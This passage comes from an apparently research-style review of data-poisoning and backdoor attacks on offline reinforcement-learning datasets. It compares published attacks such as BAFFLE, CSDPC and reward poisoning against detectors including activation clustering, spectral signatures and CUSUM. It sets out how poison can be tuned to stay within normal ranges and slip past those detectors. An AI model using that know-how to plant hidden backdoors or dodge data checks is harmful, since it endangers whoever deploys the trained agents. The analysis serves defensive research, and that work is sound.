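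They also give an example of a harmful attack that a particular test cannot detect. In a classification problem with two features, the defender projects each labelled point onto one fixed direction and compares the results with those expected from clean data. The attacker knows the direction and flips labels and shifts points so that the projections keep exactly the same distribution. When the attacker could alter half of the 150 points, the test returned a p-value of 0.24, which gives no reason for suspicion. Their formulas imply that the same change moves the altered points by about seven standard deviations along the perpendicular direction, so a defender who had also tested that direction would have found the poison easily.

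### Small changes to each transition

The most obvious way to keep the distance small is to cap the change to each transition. A small cap leaves the range, average and spread of every feature almost unchanged. If a feature has a normal distribution and the attacker shifts it by 0.05 standard deviations, the total variation distance is 0.02. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations gives 0.1, the distance in the example above.

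Small shifts add up across features, though. If an attacker shifts all 11 features of a Hopper state by a quarter of a standard deviation and the features are independent, the distance is 0.32. Correlations can make the change more visible. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the attacker raises one by a quarter of a standard deviation and lowers the other by the same amount, the distance is 0.42, compared with 0.14 if they were independent. A cap on the shift in each feature is therefore a poor guide to how visible the whole change is.

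Changes under the same size cap can also do different amounts of damage, depending on their direction. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu and Li, 2025) reports an experiment that altered 1% of a Walker2D dataset by up to 0.5 on the paper's scale. A policy was then trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions not in the dataset. Random noise reduced the policy's return from 3,718 to 3,152. Under the same cap, changing randomly chosen transitions in the direction that most increased the TD error reduced the return to 2,129.

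The effect was much weaker when Qiu and Li made smaller changes to more transitions. When they altered 10% of transitions by up to 0.05, the directed changes reduced the return by only 8%, to 3,412. So the changes that would be hardest to see did little harm when the transitions were chosen at random.

Poisoned points are easier to hide in noisy data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies regression models, which predict a number from other numbers, and treats poisoning as a trade-off between damaging the model and avoiding detection. It reports that earlier defences fail against attacks that balance the two, and that noise and uncertain predictions are central to the attacks' success. The paper's own defence, BayesClean, reduces the harm by rejecting points according to where they fall within the model's predictive variance. The same trade-off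 should exist in offline reinforcement learning, but there a defender can also use the structure of transitions, which ordinary regression data lack.

### Changes where the TD error is high

An attacker can do more harm with the same total change by choosing which transitions to alter. In *无人系统中离线强化学习的隐蔽数据投毒攻击方法*, a study of poisoning in unmanned systems, 周, 苘 and colleagues (2024) choose transitions by their TD error. They then balance keeping each change small against causing a large loss of performance. They report that performance fell by 84% at a poisoning rate of 1%. According to the Chinese abstract, this figure is an average over several tasks and algorithms.

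Qiu and Li go further and make the size of each change, εᵢ, proportional to the absolute TD error, |δᵢ|. They assume that the harm from changing transition i by εᵢ is |δᵢ| · εᵢ, and they limit the sum of the squared changes. Suppose four transitions have absolute TD errors of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Changing each by 1 gives an estimated harm of 10, and the squared changes sum to 4. Proportional changes of 1.67, 1, 0.33 and 0.33 have the same sum of squares but give an estimated harm of 12. The advantage grows when a few errors are much larger than the rest.

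The table gives the returns Qiu and Li report for CQL on Walker2D, where the clean return is 3,718. In the "equal changes" column, all selected high-error transitions have the same cap.

| Poisoning rate and size | Random noise | High TD error, equal changes | Proportional to TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5 | 3,152 | 929 | 681 |
| 1.5%, 0.33 | 3,325 | 859 | 924 |
| 5%, 0.1 | 3,619 | 2,626 | 2,188 |
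| 10%, 0.05 | 3,595 | 2,987 | 2,693 |

Most of the extra damage comes from selecting transitions with high TD errors. Proportional changes usually add some damage, although in the second row they did slightly less than equal changes. The attack was strongest when it moved a few transitions a long way, which is also when a detector has the best chance of finding them. Part of this pattern may come from how Qiu and Li set the budgets. The rate times the size is about the same in every row, but the rate times the squared size is ten times larger in the first row than in the last.

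These attacks leave most of the dataset almost unchanged, so its averages and correlations hardly change, but they disturb the tail of the TD-error distribution. Qiu and Li choose transitions that already have large errors and change them in the direction that makes those errors larger. A developer with a Q-network trained on trusted data might therefore find the poisoned transitions near the top of a ranking by |δ|.

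But clean falls would also rank high, and a Q-network trained on the suspect file might fit the altered transitions. Qiu and Li do not test how well such a ranking works.

### Features that are in range but do not fit together

Zhao and colleagues hide a backdoor trigger in the relationship between state features. They pick a feature that correlates strongly with others, set it to its 95th percentile and leave the others unchanged. One clean transition in twenty has a higher value for that feature, so a detector that checks each feature's range would accept the poisoned value.

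A detector that takes correlations into account would probably not. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. For two standardised features x and y with correlation c, it is:

D² = (x² − 2cxy + y²) / (1 − c²)

Suppose the correlation between x and y is 0.9. The attacker sets x to its 95th percentile, 1.645, and leaves y at its average, 0. Then D² is 2.706/0.19, or about 14.2. If clean data are normally distributed, only about 0.08% of clean transitions score higher. If x and y were uncorrelated, D² would be 2.7, and about 26% of clean transitions would score higher. Whether the poison evades detection therefore depends on the detector the developer uses.

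In practice, y will vary around its average. If it keeps its normal distribution and the attacker sets x to 1.645 every time, some altered transitions will fit the correlation by chance. For example, a y of 1.8 is consistent with an x of 1.645. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 51% of the altered transitions, and one with a rate of 1% would catch about 65%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, precision would be about 96% with the first threshold and 77% with the second.

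These figures hold only if the developer knows the correlation from clean data. If the developer estimates it from a file in which 5% of transitions carry the trigger, the estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, and D² for the transition in the example falls from 14.2 to about 7, so the trigger still stands out, but less clearly. Robot data also do not follow a normal distribution. A knee and a hip may move together in one part of a step and apart in another, so a score based on a single correlation could miss the trigger or raise many false alarms.

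The method also seems to leave a simpler trace. Zhao and colleagues describe giving every altered transition exactly the same value for the chosen feature. At a 5% poisoning rate, 50,000 transitions in a file of a million would share one value, while clean sensor readings with many decimal places seldom repeat that often. The altered rewards also share a single value, which is the maximum reward in the paper's text but the 75th percentile in its algorithm. Counting repeated values might therefore reveal this version of the attack without any anomaly score.

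More generally, the total variation limit cannot make a reliable backdoor undetectable. Suppose the poisoned policy takes a harmful action in 90% of states with the trigger and 5% of ordinary states. The set of states where it does so has probability 90% under the triggered distribution and 5% under the ordinary one, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.85. A detector could therefore distinguish the two kinds of state, as the policy does, but the developer has to find the right test without knowing what the trigger is.

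The experiments of Zhao and colleagues fit this argument. The team also tried setting features to their median, as Gong and colleagues had done in their backdoor attack. On Hopper, the resulting poisoned policy earned only 978 without the trigger, compared with 1,941 for the 95th-percentile version. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the policy confusing ordinary states with triggered ones. A trigger that looked completely normal would ruin the behaviour meant to hide the backdoor.

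### Rewards that describe a different task

An attacker who alters only rewards leaves the states, actions and next states unchanged, so checks on the robot's movement will find nothing wrong. The new reward may also be a value that is common elsewhere in the file.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raise the rewards for actions close to those of a bad policy and lower the rewards for actions close to those of good policies. The new rewards follow a consistent rule, so the poisoned dataset is equivalent to a clean one from an environment with a different reward function.

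Probably the best argument that poison can pass as clean data is that consistent changes can look like part of the task. The cart's reward should equal its next speed, but an attacker could add 1 whenever the push is below −0.9. This alters 5% of the transitions, all in the same way. The altered transitions have similar altered neighbours, so Local Outlier Factor gives most of them a score near 1. The file now describes a task in which hard braking earns a bonus, and to reject that bonus as false, the developer has to know from some other source that it doesn't exist.

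Developers can often check whether rewards have been tampered with. In a simulator, they can recompute every reward from the reward formula. With a clean reference set, they can train a model to predict the reward from the rest of the transition and look for large prediction errors. But if the rewards come from people's ratings, there may be no formula, and a dishonest rater may look much like one with unusual preferences.

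Xu and colleagues tested a less subtle attack than this. They let each reward change by up to twice the largest absolute reward in the dataset. If that maximum is 5, a reward of 3 could become 13, which a simple range check would catch. They also set the total change equal to what reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards would take. If the average absolute reward is half the maximum, the attack has to alter at least 15% of transitions to reach that total, more than the roughly 1 to 10% considered here.

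With this budget, the attack lowered the normalised score of one algorithm on Walker2D from 80.2 to 31.9. On a HalfCheetah dataset, it lowered another algorithm's score only from 91.0 to 76.2. When Xu and colleagues halved the largest allowed change and kept the total the same, the attack did slightly more damage on the two datasets they tried. In Qiu and Li's results, by contrast, spreading the changes out made the attack much weaker. Many moderate reward changes may therefore be enough if they all favour the same bad policy. Nobody appears to have shown that this still works with 5% of transitions altered and every reward inside its normal range.

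### Claims of stealth and measured detection

Most of these papers call their attacks stealthy, but they define the word differently. For Xu and colleagues, an attack is stealthy if it stays within limits on the size of each change and on the total. Zhao and colleagues measure stealth by the reward that the policy earns without the trigger. By that standard, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% made the attack on Hopper much less stealthy, since the reward fell from 1,941 to 937. In *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, an attack is stealthy if the policy performs normally after offline training and gets worse only when it later continues to learn online. None of these definitions involves an anomaly score.

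Qiu and Li make the more specific claim in their abstract that their attack evades "state-of-the-art statistical and spectral defenses". In the December 2025 version of the paper, they measure only the returns of the trained policies, and there appears to be no later version with a detection experiment. Zhao and colleagues claim to bypass anomaly filters but report no detection rate either.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, replace the actions that contribute most to a trajectory's return. The new actions come from a generator trained on the dataset's states and actions, which should help them look plausible. On a Walker2D dataset, one algorithm's normalised score fell from 109.9 to 25.7. The paper calls the actions covert but does not test a detector. If the recorded next state stays the same, it will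 often not match what the new action would produce, and a model of the robot's dynamics might detect the mismatch.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) do measure detection in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. They attack agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent starts with a model trained on a million clean transitions and then updates it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker can change the recorded next state in 10% of the new transitions. This differs from ordinary offline training, but the developer faces a similar problem.

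Hu and colleagues make each change about as large as the clean model's usual prediction error, rather than as small as possible. A detector that compares recorded next states with the model's predictions then measures errors of a normal size.

Their detector measures this prediction error at every step of a trajectory. It keeps a running total that grows when errors are larger than usual and never falls below zero, and the highest total becomes the trajectory's score. This method, called CUSUM, can pick up a run of slightly large errors that would look harmless individually. A "concealment weight" sets how much the attacker prioritizes keeping errors normal-sized over doing damage. The results below are for a robot arm pushing an object and a simulated human walking.

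| Task | Concealment weight | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

With the highest weight, the detector did little better than guessing. These figures are for whole trajectories, so finding the altered transitions within them would be a further task. Hu and colleagues also used small samples, with 50 clean and 50 poisoned trajectories for Push and only 10 of each for Humanoid-Walk, where one trajectory changes recall by ten percentage points.

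The well-hidden poison did limited harm on these two tasks. The agent's return fell by 8% on Push at a weight of 0.9, and by 11% on Humanoid-Walk at a weight of 0.99, where the detector did no better than at 0.9. The largest fall across all 12 tasks was 25%, on a task for which Hu and colleagues report no CUSUM result. Lower weights often caused more damage. The experiment shows that harmful poison can be hard to detect, but not that an attack can remain hidden while causing the 80% losses reported elsewhere.

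Filtering by prediction error did not help either. On Humanoid-Walk, Hu and colleagues tried a defence that discards the 20% of transitions with the largest errors during training, and the attack did more damage than it did without the filter. They suspect that the filter removed clean transitions and kept the poisoned ones.

In a file stored in time order, changing only the next state would leave a mismatch with the following record. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that changes the state in both places, which a comparison of neighbouring records would not detect. With 5% of transitions altered, the return on Humanoid-Walk was 784, compared with 868 for the clean agent.

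In the main experiments, the attacker had a large advantage because it had access to the same model that the detector used as its reference. The changes were small enough to hide in that model's errors. A developer with a more accurate model, or one the attacker had never seen, might detect more of the poison, and Hu and colleagues do not rule out stronger detectors.

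## Do feature scores find backdoor triggers?

BAFFLE (Gong et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) is the fullest published test of activation clustering and spectral signatures on offline reinforcement-learning data. Both methods look for unusual activations inside a trained network. Gong and colleagues conclude that their backdoor is hard to detect, and their average results support this, but individual results vary widely around those averages. Clustering separated the poisoned samples perfectly with one learning algorithm but found none of them with another trained on the same file.

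### The BAFFLE experiment

The experiment covers Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Carla-Lane. In each dataset, Gong and colleagues replaced 10% of the transitions with poisoned ones. They chose the transitions at random because a regular pattern could make the attack easier to detect.

For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their medians in the clean data, so each value is ordinary by itself. For Carla-Lane, the trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of the camera image, covering 0.7% of it. Every poisoned transition combines the trigger with a harmful action and a reward at the 75th percentile of the clean rewards. Gong and colleagues avoided higher rewards because many very high values would look suspicious.

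They then trained agents on each poisoned dataset with nine algorithms. The simplest is behavioural cloning (BC), which copies the recorded actions. Another, implicit Q-learning (IQL), avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. The other seven are CQL, AWAC, BCQ, BEAR, PLAS-P, TD3+BC and SAC-off, an offline version of soft actor-critic.

The backdoor worked on all four tasks. Without the trigger, poisoning lowered the agents' performance by only 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task.

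Gong and colleagues then ran both detectors on the poisoned agents' activations. The clustering method flagged any cluster with less than 35% of the data. The spectral method removed 1.2 times as many samples as were poisoned, which is 12% of the data at this poisoning rate. Its precision therefore cannot exceed 83%.

### Results for each task and algorithm

The tables give precision / recall in per cent, averaged over five repeats. Random flagging would have a precision of about 10%.

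Activation clustering:

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 9.0 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 |
| BC | 8.2 / 5.6 | 5.8 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 78.9* | 52.3 / 100 |
| BCQ | 4.4 / 1.5 | 10.8 / 3.5 | 9.3 / 52.4* | 0 / 0 |
| BEAR | 14.7 / 20.1 | 10.0 / 49.8* | 9.0 / 7.3 | 0 / 0 |
| CQL | 18.6 / 25.1 | 0 / 0 | 98.7 / 70.0 | 100 / 100 |
| IQL | 17.0 / 33.4 | 10.0 / 24.0 | 36.0 / 100 | 89.3 / 100 |
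| PLAS-P | 17.6 / 31.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7.7 / 34.0* |
| SAC-off | 18.8 / 28.6 | 10.0 / 24.9 | 0 / 0 | 8.1 / 9.4 |
| TD3+BC | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.5 / 14.7 | 92.0 / 91.4 |

Spectral signatures:

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 4.4 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| BC | 0 / 0 | 26.0 / 30.2 | 13.9 / 16.3 | 66.7 / 76.8 |
| BCQ | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 39.0 / 45.7 | 0 / 0 |
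| BEAR | 0 / 0 | 12.7 / 14.9 | 5.0 / 9.9* | 4.3 / 5.1 |
| CQL | 19.4 / 21.9 | 0 / 0 | 24.5 / 62.0* | 31.1 / 35.0 |
| IQL | 13.3 / 15.9 | 7.1 / 8.3 | 63.4 / 73.9 | 0 / 0 |
| PLAS-P | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.6 / 50.2* | 0 / 0 |
| SAC-off | 31.1 / 35.0 | 9.4 / 12.3 | 0 / 0 | 50.7 / 59.3 |
| TD3+BC | 14.1 / 16.7 | 7.1 / 8.3 | 8.3 / 7.4* | 23.9 / 61.0* |

An asterisk marks a result that does not seem to fit the stated settings. If 10% of the observations carried the trigger, the BC result on Walker2D would mean clustering flagged 79% of the data, although the rule allows it to flag less than 35%. The spectral method's recall should be 1.2 times its precision, but for CQL on Walker2D it is 2.5 times. These figures may be misprints or come from different settings, so they deserve less weight. The best clustering results do not have this problem.

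Precision varied widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. On Carla-Lane, clustering had an average precision of about 39%, but its precision was above 50% for four algorithms and below 10% for the other five. On HalfCheetah, clustering did no better than random flagging for eight of the nine algorithms, and the spectral method did no better for seven. Across all 36 combinations of task and algorithm, clustering had a precision above 10% in 12 cases and the spectral method in 14.

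The best results are unlikely to be luck. Clustering's average precision over five repeats exceeded 80% with CQL on Walker2D and with CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on Carla-Lane. It must have found poisoned samples in every repeat of those four cases, because finding none in one repeat would have limited the average to at most 80%.

The zeros are harder to interpret. For clustering, a zero could mean that the flagged cluster contained no poisoned samples, or that both clusters held more than 35% of the data, so the method flagged nothing. In the second case, the activations might still contain a usable signal that the rule missed.

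The spectral method always flags some samples, and flagging the same number at random would have caught about 12% of the poison. The method caught none in 13 of the 36 cases, which is much worse than chance. One possible reason is that the trigger moves activations towards the average along the main direction of variation. The method gives its lowest scores to samples near that average, so the poison would rank below most of the clean data. A measure such as AUC would show whether this happened, but Gong and colleagues report results at only one threshold.

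Different settings might also help. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested the method on models of program code and found that the usual settings were not the best in over two thirds of attack scenarios. It also recommends judging the method by the share of unflagged samples that are clean, because this predicted the backdoor's remaining strength better than recall did.

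By that measure, some of the BAFFLE results look more useful. With CQL on Walker2D, deleting everything clustering flagged would have lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to about 3%. With IQL, the same deletion would have removed all the poison, but also about 20% of the clean data. The IQL result has an F1 of only 0.53, but a developer with plenty of data might prefer it.

Gong and colleagues do not report deleting the flagged data and retraining, so it is unclear whether a backdoor would survive at 3%. Zhao and colleagues tested a different backdoor by poisoning a random 5% of a Walker2D dataset. Showing the trigger every ten steps reduced a CQL agent's return only from 3,485 to 2,972. Removing most of the poison might therefore be enough to weaken an attack that poisons randomly chosen transitions.

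Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for a hidden trigger instead of scoring the data. It identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents. The researchers suggest it missed the others because their backdoor has no single target action.

### How detection depends on the learning algorithm

For each task, all nine algorithms were trained on the same poisoned file, so the differences between their results do not come from the data. Averaged over the four tasks, clustering had an F1 of 0.51 with CQL and 0.46 with IQL, but below 0.03 with AWAC. Clustering was unreliable even with CQL, because it found nothing on HalfCheetah.

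In these results, detection did not work best where the backdoor was strongest, even though a strong backdoor needs a network that responds to the trigger. On Carla-Lane, the trigger reduced the BCQ agent's return from 221 to 23, yet neither method found any of the poison. The IQL agent's return fell only from 420 to 379, but clustering found all of the poison with 89% precision. On Hopper, the BC agent's return fell from 3,544 to 699, and neither method did better than chance.

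This weakens the argument that a successful attack must leave a detectable trace. The BCQ agent drove differently on triggered images, so it must have processed them differently somewhere. But that difference did not show up in the one layer and few directions the detectors examined. Clustering keeps only the three directions with the most variation, and the spectral method keeps only one. In a driving task, these directions may mostly describe the shape of the road.

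The results could also depend on which network the activations come from. Gong and colleagues take them from the penultimate layer of "the agent's network", but several of these algorithms train more than one network. BCQ, for example, uses a separate generative model to propose actions similar to the recorded ones. If that model learns the link between the trigger and the harmful action, another network's activations might show little of it. This would not explain the poor results with AWAC, which has no such model.

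The quality of the trained agent doesn't explain the pattern either. On Carla-Lane, the four algorithms for which clustering worked included the three best drivers (BC, CQL and IQL) but also TD3+BC, which drove badly. On Walker2D, AWAC produced one of the best agents, but clustering found almost nothing. A developer therefore has no obvious way to tell in advance which algorithm will reveal the poisoned samples.

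### Combining flags from several algorithms

An obvious response is to train several agents on the suspect file and combine their flags. Nobody appears to have tried this on offline reinforcement-learning data, but the BAFFLE results allow rough estimates if we treat each average as the result of a single run.

Combining CQL and IQL would have worked well on two tasks. Flagging only the samples that both agents flag gives 100% precision and recall on Carla-Lane, and at least 98.7% precision and 70% recall on Walker2D. Flagging every sample that either agent flags would raise recall on Walker2D to 100% but lower precision to about 36%. However, the developer would not know that these are the two best algorithms without already knowing which samples are poisoned.

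A majority vote across the nine agents avoids this choice but does much worse. On Carla-Lane, clustering found no poison with AWAC, BCQ or BEAR, so a poisoned image would need five votes from the other six agents, including at least one from PLAS-P or SAC-off. Clustering flagged only 34% of the poison with PLAS-P and 9% with SAC-off, so the vote would catch at most 43%, even though clustering with CQL alone caught all of it. On HalfCheetah, voting would probably not help, because clustering got no useful signal from any of the nine agents.

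Agreement between a few algorithms may be more informative than a vote among all of them. On Carla-Lane, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC would each have flagged about 10% or 11% of the images, and mostly the same ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. But algorithms can also agree on clean data. If 10% of the images show a sharp bend, several networks might put them in their own cluster. A developer could tell a bend from a white patch by looking at the flagged images, but would find it harder to recognise a suspicious set of joint velocities.

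The nearest published work combines detection methods instead of learning algorithms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies both methods to the same medical-image classifier. One of its rules flags an image only if it belongs to a small cluster and has a spectral score in the top 10% of its class. A similar rule would have caught no poison in the BAFFLE data for IQL on Carla-Lane. Clustering found all the poison there, but none of it was in the top 12% of spectral scores.

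The same paper includes tests on completely clean data, because the 35% limit does not remove every false alarm. Gong and colleagues report no such control. One would be useful here, because an agent's flags are weak evidence of poisoning if the same agent produces similar flags on a clean file.

### Image patches and median velocities

The average F1 of the two methods was 0.34 on Carla-Lane and 0.14 on the three robot tasks. Gong and colleagues suggest that the white patch is easier to find because it differs so much from the pixels around it. The median velocities, by contrast, are also common in clean data.

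This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. Carla-Lane uses images instead of sensor readings, a different kind of network, and a dataset a tenth the size of those for HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Separating these effects would require testing a faint patch on the driving images or an extreme velocity on the robots. Median values are also not always hidden, since clustering with CQL found 70% of them on Walker2D with almost no false alarms.

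Both triggers may be easier to find than a more careful attacker's, because they are the same in every poisoned sample. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that triggers can avoid leaving a strong cluster or spectral signature if they vary from sample to sample or spread their influence widely. BAFFLE does not test such triggers.

Counting repeated values would probably reveal both triggers, as with the trigger of Zhao and colleagues. In the Walker2D file, about 100,000 transitions would have exactly the same three velocities, and in the Carla-Lane file, 10,000 images would have an identical white corner. This check might not work against a noisier version of the attack, though. When Gong and colleagues added noise to the trigger during operation, the backdoor was almost as effective as before.

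### An earlier test on traffic control

The two methods had failed on a reinforcement-learning backdoor a few years earlier. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) studied a self-driving car that reduces congestion by smoothing the traffic around it. Its controller learned online in a simulator, and the attacker then retrained it on a mixture of normal and poisoned samples. The trigger was a particular combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them. One version of the attack made the car accelerate into the vehicle in front, and it worked in all 20 simulations.

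Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples, a poisoning rate of about 1%. For the spectral method, they first divided the samples into those where the car accelerated and those where it slowed down, to approximate the classes the method was designed for. The trigger samples' scores still fell within the range of the genuine samples' scores. Activation clustering did not separate trigger samples from genuine ones either. They show these results as plots and do not report precision or recall.

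The silhouette score was 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data. Both are far above the threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggested, so even the genuine traffic data would be classified as poisoned. The car's normal behaviour evidently already falls into two clear groups, so a small group of triggers has little effect on the score.

Wang and colleagues had also designed the triggers to resemble genuine data, requiring each trigger's Mahalanobis distance from the average to be below the 99th percentile of the genuine samples. That threshold was 26.98, and the centre of one set of triggers was at 15.48. For two or three normally distributed variables, the 99th percentile would be only 3.0 to 3.4. The traffic data therefore contain far more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so an attacker can place triggers much farther from the average without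 exceeding the threshold.

The poisoning rate in this test is closer to what a cautious attacker might use than the 10% in BAFFLE. But the test covers only one type of controller, and the samples came from a model that had already learned its normal behaviour online. The BAFFLE results depend heavily on the algorithm, so a failure with one controller is weak evidence of what would happen with another.

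### Tests since BAFFLE

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report precision and recall for finding backdoor triggers in an offline reinforcement-learning dataset. The reviewers of BAFFLE were concerned about the lack of tests against state-of-the-art defences. Newer work has mostly developed other attacks.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) comes closest to examining the data. Its triggers are patterns in the movement of several vehicles. The paper plots each driving trajectory's total reward against its total cost, and the poisoned datasets look much like the clean one. They differ slightly among trajectories with low reward and low cost, because poisoned trajectories are usually much shorter than normal ones. The paper treats this difference as negligible, but a detector could use trajectory length directly. Its precision is uncertain,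 because genuine crashes would also produce short trajectories.

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacks Decision Transformers and similar models, which learn to predict recorded actions from sequences of states, actions and future rewards. The attack alters a model after training, so cleaning the original dataset would not remove the backdoor, but the paper's early experiments add evidence that the type of model matters. Trigger values taken from BAFFLE never produced the intended action on HalfCheetah or Walker2D, while values optimised for the model succeeded in 56% and 37% of trials respectively. Changing the rewards made little difference, because these models do not learn by maximising reward. If a model barely learns a trigger, its activations may contain no trace of it, even though the same data could plant a backdoor in another agent.

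Zhao and colleagues repeated the BAFFLE attack at a 10% poisoning rate to compare it with their own attack. On Hopper, their poisoned CQL agent earned 951 without the trigger, while a clean agent earned about 2,000. The poisoned CQL agent in the original experiment, which used a different Hopper dataset, earned 3,075. A developer who knew roughly what return to expect would have noticed a problem with Zhao and colleagues' agent in ordinary testing, but would not have learned which transitions were poisoned.

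## Small perturbations at a 5 percent poisoning rate: two tests

A backdoor needs a trigger that the trained policy can recognise, and a detector can look for that trigger. An attacker who only wants the policy to fail can instead make small changes throughout the data, with no trigger. Two studies tested how well anomaly scores find such changes at a poisoning rate of 5%. Zhou and colleagues tried GradCon on robot data, and Lobo and colleagues tried Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor on smaller datasets, two of them from medical simulations.

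Both teams conclude that their altered data is hard to tell from clean data. Most of their results support this, but Isolation Forest did better on one dataset than Lobo and colleagues suggest, and GradCon may not have responded to the poison at all.

### An attack on rare behaviour

Zhou and colleagues' attack, CSDPC (short for "collapsing sequence-level data-policy coverage"), targets behaviour that is rare in the dataset but that the policy still needs. They give the example of driving data, where long stretches of straight road can overshadow a few important turns. An agent that never sees a proper turn will probably handle turns badly, even if the rest of the data is perfect.

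In continuous data, almost no sequence of states and actions occurs twice, so Zhou and colleagues first group similar state-action pairs into clusters (eight for Walker2D). They describe each sequence, usually five steps long, by the clusters it passes through, ignoring immediate repeats. CSDPC shifts the states and actions in the rarest patterns so that they count as common patterns. Each shift is at most 5% of the largest absolute value in that state or action. The paper describes no changes to the rewards.

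The theoretical argument concerns coverage, meaning how well the recorded data matches the situations that a policy will meet. For a state-action pair, let d be how often the policy would visit it and μ how often it occurs in the dataset. The concentrability coefficient, C, is the largest value of d/μ over all pairs in the dataset. If a policy spends 2% of its time on a turn that makes up 0.5% of the data, the ratio for that turn is 4. A known result limits the expected error in Q to:

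2 · R_max · C · ε / (1 − γ)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the network's error on the recorded data. Zhou and colleagues extend this to a sequence τ of l steps. The environment's own probabilities are the same for the policy and the dataset, so they cancel, which leaves only the probabilities of the actions:

d(τ)/μ(τ) = product over the l steps of π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ≤ C^l

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the frequency of that action in that state in the data. If no ratio exceeds C, the product over l steps cannot exceed C^l. With C = 2 and five steps, the limit is 32.

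This shows only that errors could be large. If C is 2, ε is 0.1 and rewards are never negative, the bound on the sum of the errors over five steps is 6.4 times the largest possible value of Q. That sum can never exceed five times the same value, so the bound adds no information in this case.

The theory also explains why rare behaviour matters better than it explains why such small changes should do serious harm. The coefficient covers only sequences that occur in the dataset, because μ is zero for all others. If the attack removed a rare pattern completely, the pattern would drop out of the calculation, and C could even fall. A state that crosses the border between two clusters gets a new label but hardly moves, so a neural network still has almost the same data to learn from in that region.

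### How much damage it did

Zhou and colleagues report very serious harm. The table shows the share of return the agents lost, averaged over four learning algorithms (CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behavioural cloning). For the "features" columns, the attacker first trained an agent on clean data, then clustered its internal features instead of the raw numbers.

| Task | 1% altered, raw data | 1% altered, features | 5% altered, raw data | 5% altered, features |
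|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 87% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Hopper | 89% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 86% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Carla-Lane | 68% | 85% | 82% | 88% |
| Average | 83% | 90% | 89% | 93% |

The size of the changes made little difference. With 1% of the data altered and changes capped at 5%, the return of a CQL agent on Walker2D fell from 3,132 to 438. Raising the cap to 25% lowered the return only a little further, to 299.

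Qiu, Zhao and Li, whose attack targets transitions with high TD errors, found much weaker effects from small changes. Their best attack altered 10% of a Walker2D dataset by 0.05 and reduced the return of CQL by 28% and of BCQ and BEAR by 20% each. Zhou and colleagues report losses of 84% to 91% for the same three algorithms with a tenth as many altered transitions. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the two papers measure the size of changes differently and alter different transitions, but the gap is large enough that an independent replication would be valuable.

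Another result is even harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker with access to only 1% of the data, and report losses of 70% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 73% at a rate of 5%. An attacker with access to 1% of the data cannot alter 5% of it, so the rate presumably refers to the accessible part. If so, the 1% result means that altering about 100 transitions out of a million, by at most 5% each, reduced the agent's return by 70%. That would be remarkable, but Zhou and colleagues do not comment on it.

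Some other experiments fit the idea that rare sequences are the weak point. Without the step that ignores repeats, the Walker2D agent had a return of 971 instead of 438. A version of CQL that learns from five steps at a time lost 91% of its return, compared with 86% for the ordinary version. But Zhou and colleagues list only one random seed for each simulator, so each figure may come from a single training run, and differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

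The version in the proceedings of UAI 2025, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, has the same abstract, in which Zhou and colleagues report the 90% loss at a 1% poisoning rate but do not mention detection. In the body of the paper, they write that the attack "can evade existing detection methods", although they report results for only one detection method.

### The GradCon results

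GradCon scores an input by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it and how its gradient differs from those of normal data. Zhou and colleagues used it on data with 5% of transitions altered. The table shows their results, plus an F1 column calculated from the printed precision and recall.

| Task | Column | Precision | Recall | F1, printed | F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
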